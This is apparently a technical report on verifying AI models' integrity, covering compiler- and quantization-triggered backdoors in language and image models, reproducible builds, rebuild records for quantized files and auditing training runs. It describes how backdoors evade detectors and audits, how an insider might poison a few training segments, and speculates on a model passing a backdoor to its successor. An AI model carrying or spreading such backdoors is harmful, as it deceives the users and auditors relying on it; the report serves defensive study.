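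The researchers suggest running each input twice, once with a little random noise added to disrupt any hidden pattern, and checking whether the answers differ greatly. This doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a pattern that survives the noise. They also urge users of safety-critical AI to reject precompiled models and any proprietary compiler they cannot verify. Few companies could follow that advice today without giving up a lot of speed or convenience.

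### A backdoor activated by a genuine compiler

An attacker may not need to tamper with the compiler. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) produced models that behaved normally until compiled with an official, unmodified compiler. In this case the attacker is whoever supplies the model.

The attack exploits rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so rearranging a calculation to make it faster can slightly change the result. This hardly matters with normal models. When Chen and colleagues compared original and compiled models on 100 random inputs in each setting, the outputs differed by less than about a millionth and the model's final answer never changed. But the attacker's models were trained to be extremely sensitive to these differences when an input contained a trigger.

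The main tests covered six image classifiers, three compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime), an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU. The trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer no more often than chance before compilation and 96.6% to 100% of the time afterwards, depending on the classifier, compiler and hardware. On ordinary images, the original and compiled versions gave the same answer at least 99.9% of the time.

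Chen and colleagues also ran four backdoor detectors (Neural Cleanse, SCAn, MM-BD and STRIP) on the models before compilation. The models scored about the same as clean ones, while models with a conventional backdoor looked much more suspicious. The backdoor had no effect in the version the detectors examined, so these results don't mean the detectors were badly designed.

The attack also worked with two other compilers and on two small language models that classify text. It made one image model misbehave only with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU, where the trigger worked 99.8% of the time. In the other five settings, the trigger worked about as often as expected by chance. An insider who knew which hardware the evaluators used could in principle target a different setup in the company's data centres. But the models tested were all classifiers, far smaller than the models behind today's chatbots,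 and the study did not test whether the method works on long generated answers.

Further training weakened the backdoor but did not always remove it. In the three models tested this way, its success rate fell from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%. Chance would have been about 10% for the first two and 1% for the third.

Chen and colleagues also found "natural triggers", which nobody had planted, in 31 of the 100 most downloaded models that met their criteria on the sharing site Hugging Face. They searched for images on which a model's top two answers were almost tied, so that a tiny rounding difference could reverse their order. They then replaced less important parts of the image with random values and kept the parts that still changed the answer at least 80% of the time. The remaining triggers were fairly large, and the method did not let an attacker freely choose the answer. These results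 are good evidence that compilation can change a model's decisions, but "backdoor" seems too strong a word for most of these triggers.

The practical response for an AI developer is to test the compiled model on the same type of chip that will serve it, and to list the compiler version and chip in the evaluators' signed statement. Testers still have to find the trigger, and compilation can make that harder. Some detectors calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and compilers often remove the functions this requires. Evaluators would therefore need to study the model both before and after compilation.

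### Whether the double test works for models

Diverse double-compiling can check TVM and other model compilers, because they are ordinary software. If an attacker infected a compiled copy of TVM but left its source clean, the test could expose the mismatch, provided that another compiler could compile all the source code. It would not detect the attack by Chen and colleagues, because the compiler in that attack matches its source.

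Checking a compiled model is harder. A developer could compile the model with two different model compilers, but neither would be compiling its own source code, so there is no second step at which the files should become identical. The developer can only run both versions on the same inputs and compare their outputs.

Because the two compilers round differently, the comparison needs a tolerance. The developer might accept the two compiled models, M1 and M2, if |M1(x) − M2(x)| ≤ ε for every tested input x, where ε is a small number such as 0.00001. But on one input, M1 could give "safe" a score of 2.3000004 and "unsafe" a score of 2.3000001, while M2 gives "safe" the same score and "unsafe" a score of 2.3000006. The two "unsafe" scores differ by only 0.0000005, which is within the tolerance, but the decision changes from "safe" to "unsafe".

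A deliberate backdoor may cause a much larger difference, but only when the trigger is present. The company could therefore also send a sample of real requests to the original, uncompiled model and investigate any clear disagreement. This should expose both ImpNet and the attack by Chen and colleagues if the sample includes a triggered request. A second compiled version would be less reliable for this comparison because one of Chen and colleagues' models misbehaved in every compiler setting they tried, which is the same problem as a backdoor shared by A and T.

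Deciding how much difference to accept is an even larger problem for training, because even honest runs seldom end with identical weights. Wheeler warned that proving a difference between two programs is harmless "can be extremely difficult" when an adversary is involved. In a model with 100 billion weights, ignoring only the last bit of each weight would leave 12.5 gigabytes unchecked. An attacker may not be able to fit a working backdoor into those bits, but a comparison that ignores them can't rule it out.

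Exact comparison is still useful for checking how the training data was prepared, because that step has only one correct output if the developer specifies the order of the data. Running one program twice would miss a backdoor in that program or in a library it uses. If two teams wrote the program independently, an attacker would have to corrupt both versions in the same way to avoid detection.

### Models that help build their successors

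Thompson said he could have chosen any "program-handling program" for his attack, such as an assembler or a loader. A language model that writes training code or data for the next model has a similar role. If it had a backdoor, it might pass the backdoor on to the next model.

Some of the conditions necessary for a self-reproducing model backdoor already exist. Anthropic trains models partly on text from other models, a small amount of poisoned data can plant a backdoor, and in tests recent models can sometimes complete covert tasks unnoticed. But no model backdoor described so far reproduces itself, and the idea that one could persist through several generations of models is conjecture.

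Wheeler describes the requirements for a self-reproducing compiler attack, which would also apply to a model that tampers with its successor. The model would have to recognise when it was working on its successor and add something that survived filtering and training without anyone noticing. The hardest requirement is that the successor would have to learn both the harmful behaviour and the habit of passing it on. Thompson's code could insert an exact copy of itself, whereas a model that writes training examples has to rely on another model learning the intended behaviour from them, and that behaviour may weaken or change each time.

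Compiler backdoors are fragile too, since an update can alter the code they were designed to recognise. Wheeler points out that an attacker can compensate by including several triggers. A capable model with a secret loyalty might not need fixed triggers, because it could work out how to influence each new training process. Such a model would be more dangerous than Thompson's compiler, but nobody has demonstrated one.

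Defenders would have one advantage over Thompson's victims, because code and training examples are readable. If the developer keeps everything the older model wrote, investigators can search it later. Deleting the harmful examples might not solve the problem, though, because if the developer asked the same model to write replacements, it could poison those too, just as an infected compiler infects programs compiled from clean source code.

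Using a model from another company to write the replacements would break the chain if that model were clean. Researchers in the 1980s proposed a similar remedy for compilers, recompiling everything with a different one. Wheeler notes that this mostly moves the trust from one compiler to another. Double-compiling improves on it by using the second compiler only as a check. But the check depends on getting identical files, and two models asked to write 10,000 training examples will produce different text even if both are clean.

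A second model can still review the first one's work. If the developer chooses the reviewer after the work is finished, the first model can't tailor its output to a known reviewer. The two models should share as little training data as possible. Otherwise poisoned public text, like the text Pliny planted, could reach both, and both might treat the same harmful example as normal.

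## Reproducible builds and the rebuilding of converted and quantized models

Wheeler's double-compilation test needs a compiler that gives the same output every time, and stray bytes and folder names spoiled some early attempts. Checking ordinary software by rebuilding it presents the same difficulty on a much larger scale. If a build is reproducible, an independent party, called a *rebuilder*, can repeat it and compare the result with the published program bit for bit. A mismatch could reveal tampering on the original build server, such as the file swap at SolarWinds.

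Repeating a whole training run is much harder than rebuilding software. But AI developers also convert and quantize the finished weights before serving them, and these steps are similar enough to a software build that rebuilders can often check them the same way, by repeating them and comparing the results.

### Why honest builds differ

Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, lists the common causes of differences between builds, repeating "timestamps" six times before build paths and "all the rest". Many tools write the current time into their output, so a manual page generated at 10:00 differs from one generated a minute later. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project which works on the problem across many distributions, recorded a font tool whose output depends on the computer's time zone, and packages that include the log of their own build.

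An operating system may list the same folder's files in a different order on another disk, so a packaging tool that adds files in the order it receives them can produce a different archive. A compiler may also record the folder it worked in, so building the same code in /home/anna/project and /build/project can give different programs. A newer compiler may also translate the same line of code into different instructions.

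Most fixes are simple once somebody has found the cause. A standard setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH makes tools use a fixed date instead of the clock, usually the date of the last source change. Packaging scripts can sort file names and set the time zone. Builders can use the same folder name everywhere or tell the compiler to leave the name out of its output. They also need to record tool versions. Debian's build servers write a .buildinfo file that lists the packages present during the build, so that a rebuilder can install the same versions.

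Finding the causes takes longer. Developers use disorderfs, a file system that deliberately returns files in an unusual order, to provoke differences between builds. They use diffoscope to unpack two versions of a package and locate the bytes that differ. By May 2026, according to Levsen, contributors had fixed 4,347 reproducibility bugs in Debian.

### What rebuilders check today

Debian has two services for testing reproducibility. The older one deliberately varies the build conditions to find fragile packages. The newer one, reproduce.debian.net, uses the .buildinfo file of each package Debian distributes to recreate the original build environment, then tries to produce the same bytes. Debian's release team considers the newer test the one that matters to users, because it shows whether "the binaries *they* use" can be reproduced.

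In May 2026, the newer service reproduced 95.6% of the packages built for ordinary 64-bit PCs in Debian's stable release and 97.2% of those in the next release. It reproduced 82.7% of the stable release's security updates, a much smaller set of packages.

That month Debian also announced, in *bits from the release team* (Gevers, 2026), that it "must ship reproducible packages". Its software now blocks a new package from moving towards the next release if rebuilders can't reproduce it, and blocks an existing package if it stops being reproducible. Maintainers can ask for exceptions, and Debian is not yet removing older packages that can't be reproduced.

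F-Droid, which distributes open-source Android apps, tests reproducibility when it publishes an app. Reproducible Builds reports that researchers later tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had passed, some of them more than seven years old. They rebuilt 83%, and 94% of those were still identical, so about 78% of the original group passed again. Most of the failed rebuilds depended on something that was no longer available. A reproducible build can therefore become impossible to check if nobody keeps its dependencies.

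Python packages can be rebuilt identically much less often. In a study of 12,180 popular releases, two rebuilding tools produced identical files only 15.4% and 19.1% of the time. The researchers' own software, which ignores differences it can show to be harmless, accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that had started from equivalent source code, but its users have to trust its rules for deciding what is harmless. Since much AI software is written in Python, the low rates also affect the tools that convert models.

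Independent rebuilders check some of what users install. Levsen, who presented Debian's service, counted five or six rebuilding services for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. Levsen asked more people to run their own so that users would not have to put all their trust in one operator.

Users have to choose to consult these results, so most Debian users probably rely on somebody else to notice a mismatch. The program debian-repro-status compares the packages on a computer with a rebuilder's findings, and in Levsen's example 60 of 2,268 packages had failed. *debian-repro-status 0.4.0 released* (kpcyrd, 2026) announced an option to query several rebuilders at once and pointed to another tool that can refuse packages nobody has reproduced. In June, Reproducible Builds described a demonstration in which an installation succeeds only if every dependency is reproducible too.

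kpcyrd hesitated to show how many parties had reproduced each package. Two of the addresses in kpcyrd's example belong to the same Debian service, so a simple count of addresses could make one rebuilder look like two.

### What a matching build does not cover

SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* explains that the framework doesn't require independent rebuilds because they don't address threats to a program's source, dependencies or distribution. Everyone who rebuilt XZ from the poisoned archive would have reproduced the backdoor, and rebuilding would also reproduce malicious code from a package that the build pulls in. A compromised server can also give a user a different file from the one rebuilders checked, so users still have to compare the hash of their own copy with that of the checked file.

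SLSA also warns that rebuilders must be independent. If they all run the same software and a malicious build request can exploit a flaw in it, one attacker could compromise them all. The concern is realistic because the rebuilding services for Debian, Arch Linux and Fedora all use the same program, rebuilderd. Sharing it saves volunteers a lot of work, and several operators are still better than one, but their matching results are weaker evidence than if they used different software.

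An owner of closed software who wants its builds independently reproduced must either show the source code to several outside rebuilders, which SLSA calls unacceptable in many cases, or set up independent rebuilders in-house, which SLSA says would probably be prohibitively expensive. SLSA says a future Build Level 4 might include reproducible builds.

### Repeating a model conversion

Model conversion is much easier to reproduce than most of these builds because it has few inputs. If a tool only moves the same numbers into another file format, anyone with the original weights can repeat the conversion or compare the two files number by number. Quantization changes the numbers, so nobody can recover the originals from the result. But anyone with the original weights, the same tool and the same settings can repeat the quantization and compare the files.

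Nobody seems to have published figures like Debian's for how often rebuilding a converted or quantized model gives identical files. The design of each method gives some indication of what a rebuilder would need.

| Method | How it chooses the stored values | Extra inputs for a rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest, NF4, FP4 | Applies a fixed rule to the weights | None |
| GGUF k-quants | Searches for the scale that fits each small group of weights best | None |
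| GGUF i-quants, GPTQ, AWQ | Also takes account of how the model responds to sample text | The exact sample text |
| Stochastic quantization | Rounds some weights up or down at random | The random seed and generator |

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp and Ollama, two popular programs for running models on one's own computer. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) describes GGUF's *k-quants* as probably the most widely used quantization methods and reports more than 70,000 such models on Hugging Face. The k-quant procedure divides the weights into blocks of 256 and each block into smaller groups. For each group it tries slightly different scales and keeps one that gives a small rounding error. Nothing in the procedure is random, so the same program should give the same file on the same machine.

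A different machine could produce a slightly different file, because it may do the arithmetic in another order and round differently. For example, if a method rounds to the nearest 0.1, 0.2499999 becomes 0.2, while 0.2500001 becomes 0.3. A single weight that crosses such a boundary changes the hash of the whole file. Rebuilders can reduce this problem by using the same type of chip and the same compiled program as the publisher.

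Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ also need *calibration data*, sample texts that the tool runs through the model to decide how to scale or round its weights. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used each of these two methods to make four versions of each model, changing only which texts they drew from a public collection. A publisher who lists only "GPTQ, 4-bit" has therefore not given rebuilders enough information.

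Some users never download a quantized file, because the popular Transformers library can apply several of the simpler quantization methods on their own computers. In that case there is no published quantized file to compare, and users have to trust their own copy of the library.

### What to record for a rebuild

A model's rebuild record should do the same job as Debian's .buildinfo file. It needs to contain:

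- the hashes of the original weights, configuration and tokenizer
- the exact version of the conversion tool and of the libraries it used, preferably with their hashes
- the full command, including the quantization type, the size of the groups that share a scale and any layers that keep more bits
- the hash and order of any calibration data, and any random seeds
- the type of chip, the driver version and the number of parallel threads
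- the hash of every output file

The exact software version matters because the code may be the only full description of the method. Egashira and colleagues believed they were the first to write down the k-quant algorithm outside its source code, and their description covers one specific release of llama.cpp. The exact settings matter too, because Q4_K_S and Q4_K_M are both 4-bit types but store different shares of the model's layers with extra bits.

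Someone should also keep copies of the tool and the calibration data, since F-Droid's experience suggests that a version number is of little use once the software is no longer available.

Two files with identical weights may still have different hashes, for example because one contains a newer version number. It is better to compare every field and require an explanation for each difference than to compare only the weights. A GGUF file can also contain a *chat template*, the text that the program puts around each user's message before the model reads it, and changing the template can change how the model behaves. A checker who ignores the template leaves an opening like the one the 3CX attackers used in Microsoft's signature check.

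For a closed model, a rebuilder needs the original weights, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. Quantization, however, takes far less computing than training. The developer could let an outside auditor run the conversion on a machine that the auditor controls inside the developer's data centre. The weights would stay there, and an executive could not simply order an employee to report a match.

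### Many originals, one quantized file

A match shows that the tool converted the original faithfully, but the quantized model may still behave differently from the original because quantization discards information.

Four bits can represent 16 values. A simple method stores each weight as a whole number from −8 to 7, along with a step size that a group of weights shares. To get the stored number, the tool divides the weight by the step and rounds:

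stored number = round(weight ÷ step)

Dividing weights of 0.26 and 0.34 by a step of 0.10 gives 2.6 and 3.4, which both round to 3. When the model runs, it multiplies the stored number by the step, so both weights become 0.30, as does every other weight between 0.25 and 0.35.

Suppose a tiny content filter adds up ten weights and blocks a request if the total exceeds 3.2. If each weight is 0.34, the total is 3.4 and the filter blocks the request. Quantization rounds each weight to 0.3, which lowers the total to 3.0, so the quantized filter lets the request through. A different filter with ten weights of 0.26 has a total of 2.6 and lets the request through even before quantization, but it produces the same quantized file. A rebuilder who starts from either original will therefore report a match.

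In a normal model, most of the rounding errors from quantization are small and roughly cancel out, but an attacker can arrange for them not to. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) prove in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* that two models can give the same quantized file and still behave differently at full precision. They pick one weight that affects the model's output on some input and move it within its rounding interval, which changes the full-precision model's output but not the quantized file.

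### Models that misbehave only after quantization

Some backdoors appear when a compiler rearranges a model's arithmetic, because they exploit the tiny rounding differences this causes. Quantization makes much larger changes to the weights, and researchers have been exploiting those changes for longer.

In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), one of the earliest demonstrations, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues altered image classifiers so that quantization would make them inaccurate. At 32 bits per weight, one altered model correctly labelled 93.2% of test images, almost the same as an unaltered version. At 8 bits, its accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing among the ten categories, while the unaltered model still scored 93.6%.

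Anyone who used that model would notice the failure immediately, so a narrower failure is more worrying. Another altered model recognised 98.9% of the images in one category at full precision and none at 8 bits, while its accuracy on the other nine categories stayed at about 92%. Someone who checked only the overall accuracy would have seen a drop of about nine points and might have blamed ordinary quantization error.

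Egashira and colleagues extended this kind of attack to GGUF's k-quants, which are more complicated than the methods in earlier attacks. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and two smaller Qwen2.5 models. For each model, they trained versions to misbehave in three different ways, but only after quantization. These are the results for Llama with one popular 4-bit type, Q4_K_M:

| What the researchers measured | Clean model, full precision | Altered model, full precision | Altered model, 4-bit |
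|---|---|---|---|
| Code samples with no security flaw found | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |

At full precision, the model in the top row wrote safer code than the clean one, which would make it more attractive to download. Its score on a general-knowledge test fell by about one point after quantization, so a routine quality check would probably not have raised suspicion. The researchers also made versions that worked with nine k-quant types at once. After quantization, the code version wrote secure code between 11% and 44% of the time, depending on the type.

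The attack works even if the person converting the model is honest. Egashira and colleagues assumed that a well-meaning volunteer would download the altered model, quantize it with an unmodified tool and share the result. Other people could have repeated the volunteer's work and confirmed that the file was correctly produced from the altered model.

### When the attacker guesses the wrong method

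An attacker outside the company may not know which quantization method the victim will use. Dardini and colleagues tested how much this matters by altering two translation models, each with a little over a billion parameters, to swap "friendly" and "hostile" when translating military messages from English into Ukrainian. At full precision, the models made none of the intended swaps. After quantization, they swapped between 56% and 85% of the terms, depending on the model and method.

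The number of bits is a poor guide to whether an attack will work. In a separate test, the researchers prepared an attack for one 8-bit method and then quantized the two models with other methods. One model reversed 84% of the terms with the intended method, 46% with the 4-bit method NF4, and only 5% with two other 4-bit methods. The other model reversed 86% with the intended method and about 5% with NF4.

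These messages were synthetic and followed a limited set of patterns, which may have made the attack easier. The attack also reduced the models' translation quality somewhat, which a strict acceptance test might have caught. Still, the experiment shows why an insider is more dangerous here. An employee usually knows, or can find out, which method the company uses, whereas an outsider has to guess.

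Dardini and colleagues suggest that using varied quantization methods could be a partial defence. An experiment by Li and colleagues makes this less promising, because they altered only an adapter, not the main model, and trained it against five quantization methods at once.

One of their adapters was for content moderation. With the main model at full precision, this adapter wrongly labelled 7.3% of the targeted unsafe requests as safe, the same rate as the legitimate adapter. After the researchers quantized the main model, the malicious adapter's rate rose to between 48% and 94%, depending on the method. With one of those methods, the legitimate adapter's rate rose only from 7.3% to 7.7%. On two other tasks, labelling financial news and choosing which software function to run, the attack succeeded at least 88% of the time.

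In that experiment, the main model and the quantization tool were genuine, and the adapter's file never changed. Checking every hash and then rebuilding the quantized model would have revealed nothing wrong.

### A malicious model or a malicious tool

Rebuilding is much more useful if the attacker has tampered with the quantization tool. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) cites two such attacks, QURA and LLMQuA, which insert a backdoor by modifying the quantization software. A rebuilder who quantizes the same original with a clean copy of the tool should get a different file. Comparing the two files can reveal the tampering even if the backdoor responds only to a phrase that no tester would think to try.

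If the original model is malicious, the clean tool reproduces the malicious quantized file exactly. The two attacks could look the same to a user, since in both cases a model that passed its tests starts to misbehave after quantization. Investigators should look at the tool and the machine that ran it if the rebuild doesn't match, and at the original weights and any adapters if it does.

A rebuild can also miss a malicious tool. If the attacker has changed the official release, as Jia Tan did with XZ, the publisher and the rebuilders may all download the same altered version. Building the tool from reviewed source code or using an independently written one would help, although an independent tool may round numbers slightly differently. An insider might instead choose harmful calibration data, and a rebuilder who uses the data listed in the record would then confirm the result. Somebody therefore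 has to review the data as well.

### Removing the hidden behaviour

Some defences change the weights before quantizing them. Egashira and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the weights could restore normal behaviour, but the right amount varied between models. Too little noise left the attack working, and too much made the model worse.

Yang and colleagues propose a more targeted correction called QVec. Let W be the original weights and Q(W) the quantized ones. QVec moves each weight away from its rounded value, then quantizes the result:

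W′ = W − α(Q(W) − W)

Here α sets the size of the correction. Rounding moved the weight of 0.34 to 0.30, a change of −0.04, so with α = 0.5 the corrected weight is 0.36, which rounds to 0.40. A weight of 0.31 becomes 0.315 and still rounds to 0.30. The correction therefore changes the rounding only of weights already fairly close to a boundary, which can be enough to disrupt the attack.

On a version of the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma that inserted a chosen keyword, QVec cut the insertion rate from between 80% and 93% to 0.07%, the same as before quantization. It was less effective against unnecessary refusals, whose rate fell from 60.7% to 10.3% with one 4-bit method, compared with 2.4% at full precision. With NF4, the correction also lowered the keyword model's score on a general-knowledge test from 38.9% to 31.9%, where guessing would score about 25%.

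QVec tries several values of α and, where examples of the attack are available, picks the value that best suppresses the attack. A defender who doesn't know what the attack does has no such examples and can only check that the model still works well, so the published results may be better than a real defender would achieve. The corrected model is also a new model, and evaluators would have to test it like any other.

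### Testing the version that users get

Running the same tests on the quantized model would expose all of these attacks, because the misbehaviour was obvious in that file. Evaluators should test the quantized weights that the developer will serve, together with any adapters, and put the hashes of those files in their signed statement.

A developer that serves one quantized version can evaluate it with little extra work by quantizing the model first and running the main evaluation on the result, which usually takes less compute to run than the original. The developer has more work to do if its engineers change the quantization method after the evaluation, or if it serves several versions. It can repeat automated tests for each version, but repeating weeks of work by human experts may be impractical.

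Li and colleagues propose a cheaper check for such cases. The tester gives the same questions, with known acceptable answers, to the full-precision and quantized versions. For each type of question, the tester then calculates:

H = answers that were acceptable before quantization and unacceptable after it ÷ all questions of that type

Suppose a model gets 180 of 200 moderation questions right at full precision. After quantization, it gets 30 of those 180 wrong but corrects 15 of its earlier mistakes. Its accuracy falls by only 7.5 percentage points, from 90% to 82.5%, but H is 15% (30 ÷ 200) because the corrections don't offset the new errors. The developer sets a limit on H for each type of question in advance, rejects any version that exceeds it and repeats the check whenever the configuration changes.

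The number of configurations can grow quickly. Li and colleagues prepared 14 quantized versions of each model, and a company that offered all 14 with each of ten adapters would have 140 combinations to check. A simpler approach would be to offer fewer combinations and have the servers refuse any the evaluators haven't approved. The publisher of an open model can't control what other people do with the weights. It can release official quantized files with test results and rebuild records, but anyone who makes their own version has to test it themselves.

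Testing the quantized file can still miss hidden triggers. Hong and colleagues also built image classifiers that misbehaved only if the model had been quantized and the image contained a particular mark. A language model could similarly require both quantization and a particular prompt, so evaluators testing the quantized file would still have to find that prompt. The language models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the attacks would work on much larger ones.

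It seems worthwhile for evaluators to rebuild a quantized file even after testing it, if the developer quantized the model in a repeatable way. A rebuild takes few resources and can expose a backdoor that a tampered tool inserted and every test prompt missed.

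## Repeating a training run to check the weights it produced

Rebuilding a quantized file confirms which original weights it came from, but not how those weights were produced. The most direct check would be to train the model again with the same data, code and settings, then compare the weights. However, a second run is expensive and seldom gives identical weights. Engineers have recently made repeatable training much cheaper, and auditors can save more by repeating only part of a run.

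### Why identical runs give different weights

Because computers round the result of nearly every addition, the order of the numbers can change the total. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, show the effect by adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 as 32-bit numbers in two different orders:

- (0.1 + (−0.1)) + 0.2 = 0.200000002980
- (0.1 + 0.2) + (−0.1) = 0.200000017881

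In the first sum, 0.1 and −0.1 cancel exactly, which leaves the closest value to 0.2 that the computer can store. In the second, the computer rounds 0.1 + 0.2, and subtracting 0.1 afterwards doesn't remove the rounding error.

A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads and combines their partial results. The order of addition can depend on the type of chip, the number of chips and how much data they process at once. Some programs add each partial result as soon as it is ready, so the order can change even when the same machine repeats a job. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a difference in the last digit caused by the order of addition can grow. Srivastava and colleagues found that models trained on different types of GPU could have similar overall accuracy but make very different predictions.

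*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists other reasons a repeated run can produce different weights. When a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, it may round once or twice. Some chips treat extremely small numbers as zero. Random number generators on different chips can produce different numbers from the same seed. A developer might therefore get the same weights every time on its own cluster, while an auditor using other chips gets different weights from the same recipe.

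### What repeatable training costs

Software can force a fixed order of addition, but some processors then sit idle until their turn. In *DASH* (2026), Qiang, Chen and colleagues measured the resulting slowdown for attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. They looked at the backward pass, the half of a training step that works out how to adjust the weights. In FlashAttention-3, a widely used program, switching on the deterministic version, which fixes the order, reduced the speed of this calculation by up to 37.9%. Rescheduling the work made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast as before.

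Attention is only part of training, so the overhead for a whole run is smaller. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts it at 1.6% to 8.2% for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on eight GPUs. Larger models often need several chips to share the calculations within each layer, and the deterministic settings of the standard communication software then cut the data rate between those chips by 64% to 89%.

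Developers have their own reasons to do some of this work. At ByteDance, a bug in a thousand-GPU training run corrupted a few numbers on one GPU, and engineers searched for five days without finding it. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool that the company now uses for such cases. The tool takes short fingerprints of the calculations in a suspect run and a reference run, then finds the first point where they differ. In eight months it helped diagnose 20 bugs in production.

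OpGuard could in principle expose an insider who had interfered with one run but not the other, as the ByteDance intern might have done. However, it takes its fingerprints on the training machines, where a capable insider could falsify them. Zhou and colleagues consider complete determinism too expensive for production and control only the avoidable sources of variation, while *DASH* describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry. Companies may mean different things by "deterministic", so an auditor should ask a developer exactly which parts of a job it can repeat.

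Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model generates its own training examples. One program generates the model's answers and another uses them to adjust the weights, so a single different word in an early answer can change the rest of the run. In 2025, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported two runs of an 8-billion-parameter model with identical training curves. With its method, generating answers took 34% longer on average. At the time, the method did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each word and include many of the largest current models.

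The slowdown from making training exactly repeatable may be shrinking quickly. In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) converted some partial results to whole numbers before adding them, because whole numbers give the same total in any order. Where possible, they also divided the work so that chips didn't need to add partial results. The program generating the answers and the one adjusting the weights then calculated exactly the same probabilities for the same words. Each training step took between 0.98 and 1.04 times as long as usual, whereas some earlier methods had reduced training speed by up to 91%.

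Zhu and colleagues wanted this agreement because small mismatches can ruin training. In one comparison on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the ordinary system's score on a mathematics test fell from 34.3% to 2.2%, while the exact version kept improving. Getting two programs to agree within a run is a weaker result than repeating the whole run, but the same technique removes one of the main obstacles to repeating it.

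### Rerunning a few segments

An auditor who can't afford to repeat a whole run can check parts of it. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and publishes a hash of each, or the root of a Merkle tree covering them all. The auditor then chooses some of the segments between checkpoints and, for each one, loads the starting checkpoint, trains on the data the developer says it used, and checks whether the result matches the next published hash. The checkpoints have to include everything that affects the next step, such as the optimizer's running averages and the state of the random number generator.

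Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, developed an early version of this idea. They assumed that exact repetition was impossible, so they accepted small differences between the developer's weights and the auditor's. They also proposed a cheaper test for the segments that nobody reruns, based on the fact that models are temporarily better at predicting text they have just trained on. For a training example d and a checkpoint W, the test calculates:

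M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

Here loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If M doesn't rise at the checkpoint just after the model supposedly trained on text d, the developer may have skipped d or invented the checkpoint. The tests can add as little as 1.3% to the computation used in the original run.

A dishonest developer might also work backwards, inventing data that would lead from one chosen checkpoint to the next. Choi and colleagues make this harder by calculating the random seed from the dataset. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data, so the developer can't design examples for a particular checkpoint in advance. The researchers concede that a check using a practical amount of computation will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few examples, and an insider may need to change no more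 than that to plant a backdoor.

Srivastava and colleagues made it possible to compare weights exactly across three types of GPU. The trainer does the calculations with extra precision and then rounds, which removes most of the tiny differences between chips. Sometimes a value falls so close to a rounding boundary that two chips would round it differently, so the trainer also logs rounding decisions for the auditor to follow. The auditor needed to correct at most about 25 values per training step. The auditor's weights matched the trainer's exactly for an image model with 23 million parameters and a fine-tuned GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

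In one scheme, the auditor repeats the whole run and compares a single Merkle root with the trainer's. If the roots differ, the two sides compare hashes halfway through the run, then halfway through whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. With 1,024 segments, ten comparisons are enough to find the segment where the runs first diverged. A judge then needs to repeat only that segment to decide who is right.

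### The odds of finding one altered segment

Suppose that an insider alters one of 1,000 segments and an auditor reruns 50 chosen at random. The auditor has a 5% chance of picking the altered one. If the insider alters 20, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − C(980, 50) ÷ C(1000, 50) ≈ 64.5%

If a training run is divided into 1,000 segments and only one has been altered, an auditor who picks segments at random would have to rerun 950 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

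Random sampling is therefore better at catching a developer who misreports a large part of its training than an insider who adds a few hundred documents once. The auditor could improve the odds of catching the insider by always rerunning segments in which the job restarted or an engineer changed a setting, then choosing the rest at random. An insider who knew this rule would try to avoid those segments, which would leave fewer chances to act.

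Rerunning 5% of a $100 million training run would cost about $5 million. Storage is also a burden. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model at about 810 gigabytes per copy, so 1,000 copies would need 810 terabytes, not counting the optimizer's data.

*SciCheck* (2026) reduces storage by choosing which segments to check after each epoch, or pass through the training data, and deleting the checkpoints not needed for those checks. This would save less for a large language model that is trained on most of its data only once. SciCheck chooses the segments using randomness, such as the next block on a public blockchain, that doesn't exist until the developer has committed to its checkpoints. A developer who knew the choice earlier could train those segments honestly and falsify the others.

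Each segment also has to start exactly where the previous one ended. Otherwise an insider could edit the weights between segments, and every rerun would still match. *OVIG* (2026) prevents this by using the same published checkpoint as the end of one segment and the start of the next.

*SciCheck* also has a less obvious weakness: it measures how far the auditor's weights are from the developer's instead of requiring an exact match. This allows an honest auditor to use different hardware, but a few poisoned documents might change the weights too little to fail the check. An exact comparison should reveal even one substituted document in a segment that the auditor reruns, which is a good reason to accept the overhead of deterministic training.

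### Sharing the work among many auditors

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained OPEN-1B so that members of the public could divide up the work of auditing the entire run. The model has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens. Gensyn published the data, a hash for every step and a full checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a single step on an ordinary Nvidia GPU, a PC processor or an Apple computer and get exactly the same bits as the original run, which used 48 data-centre GPUs.

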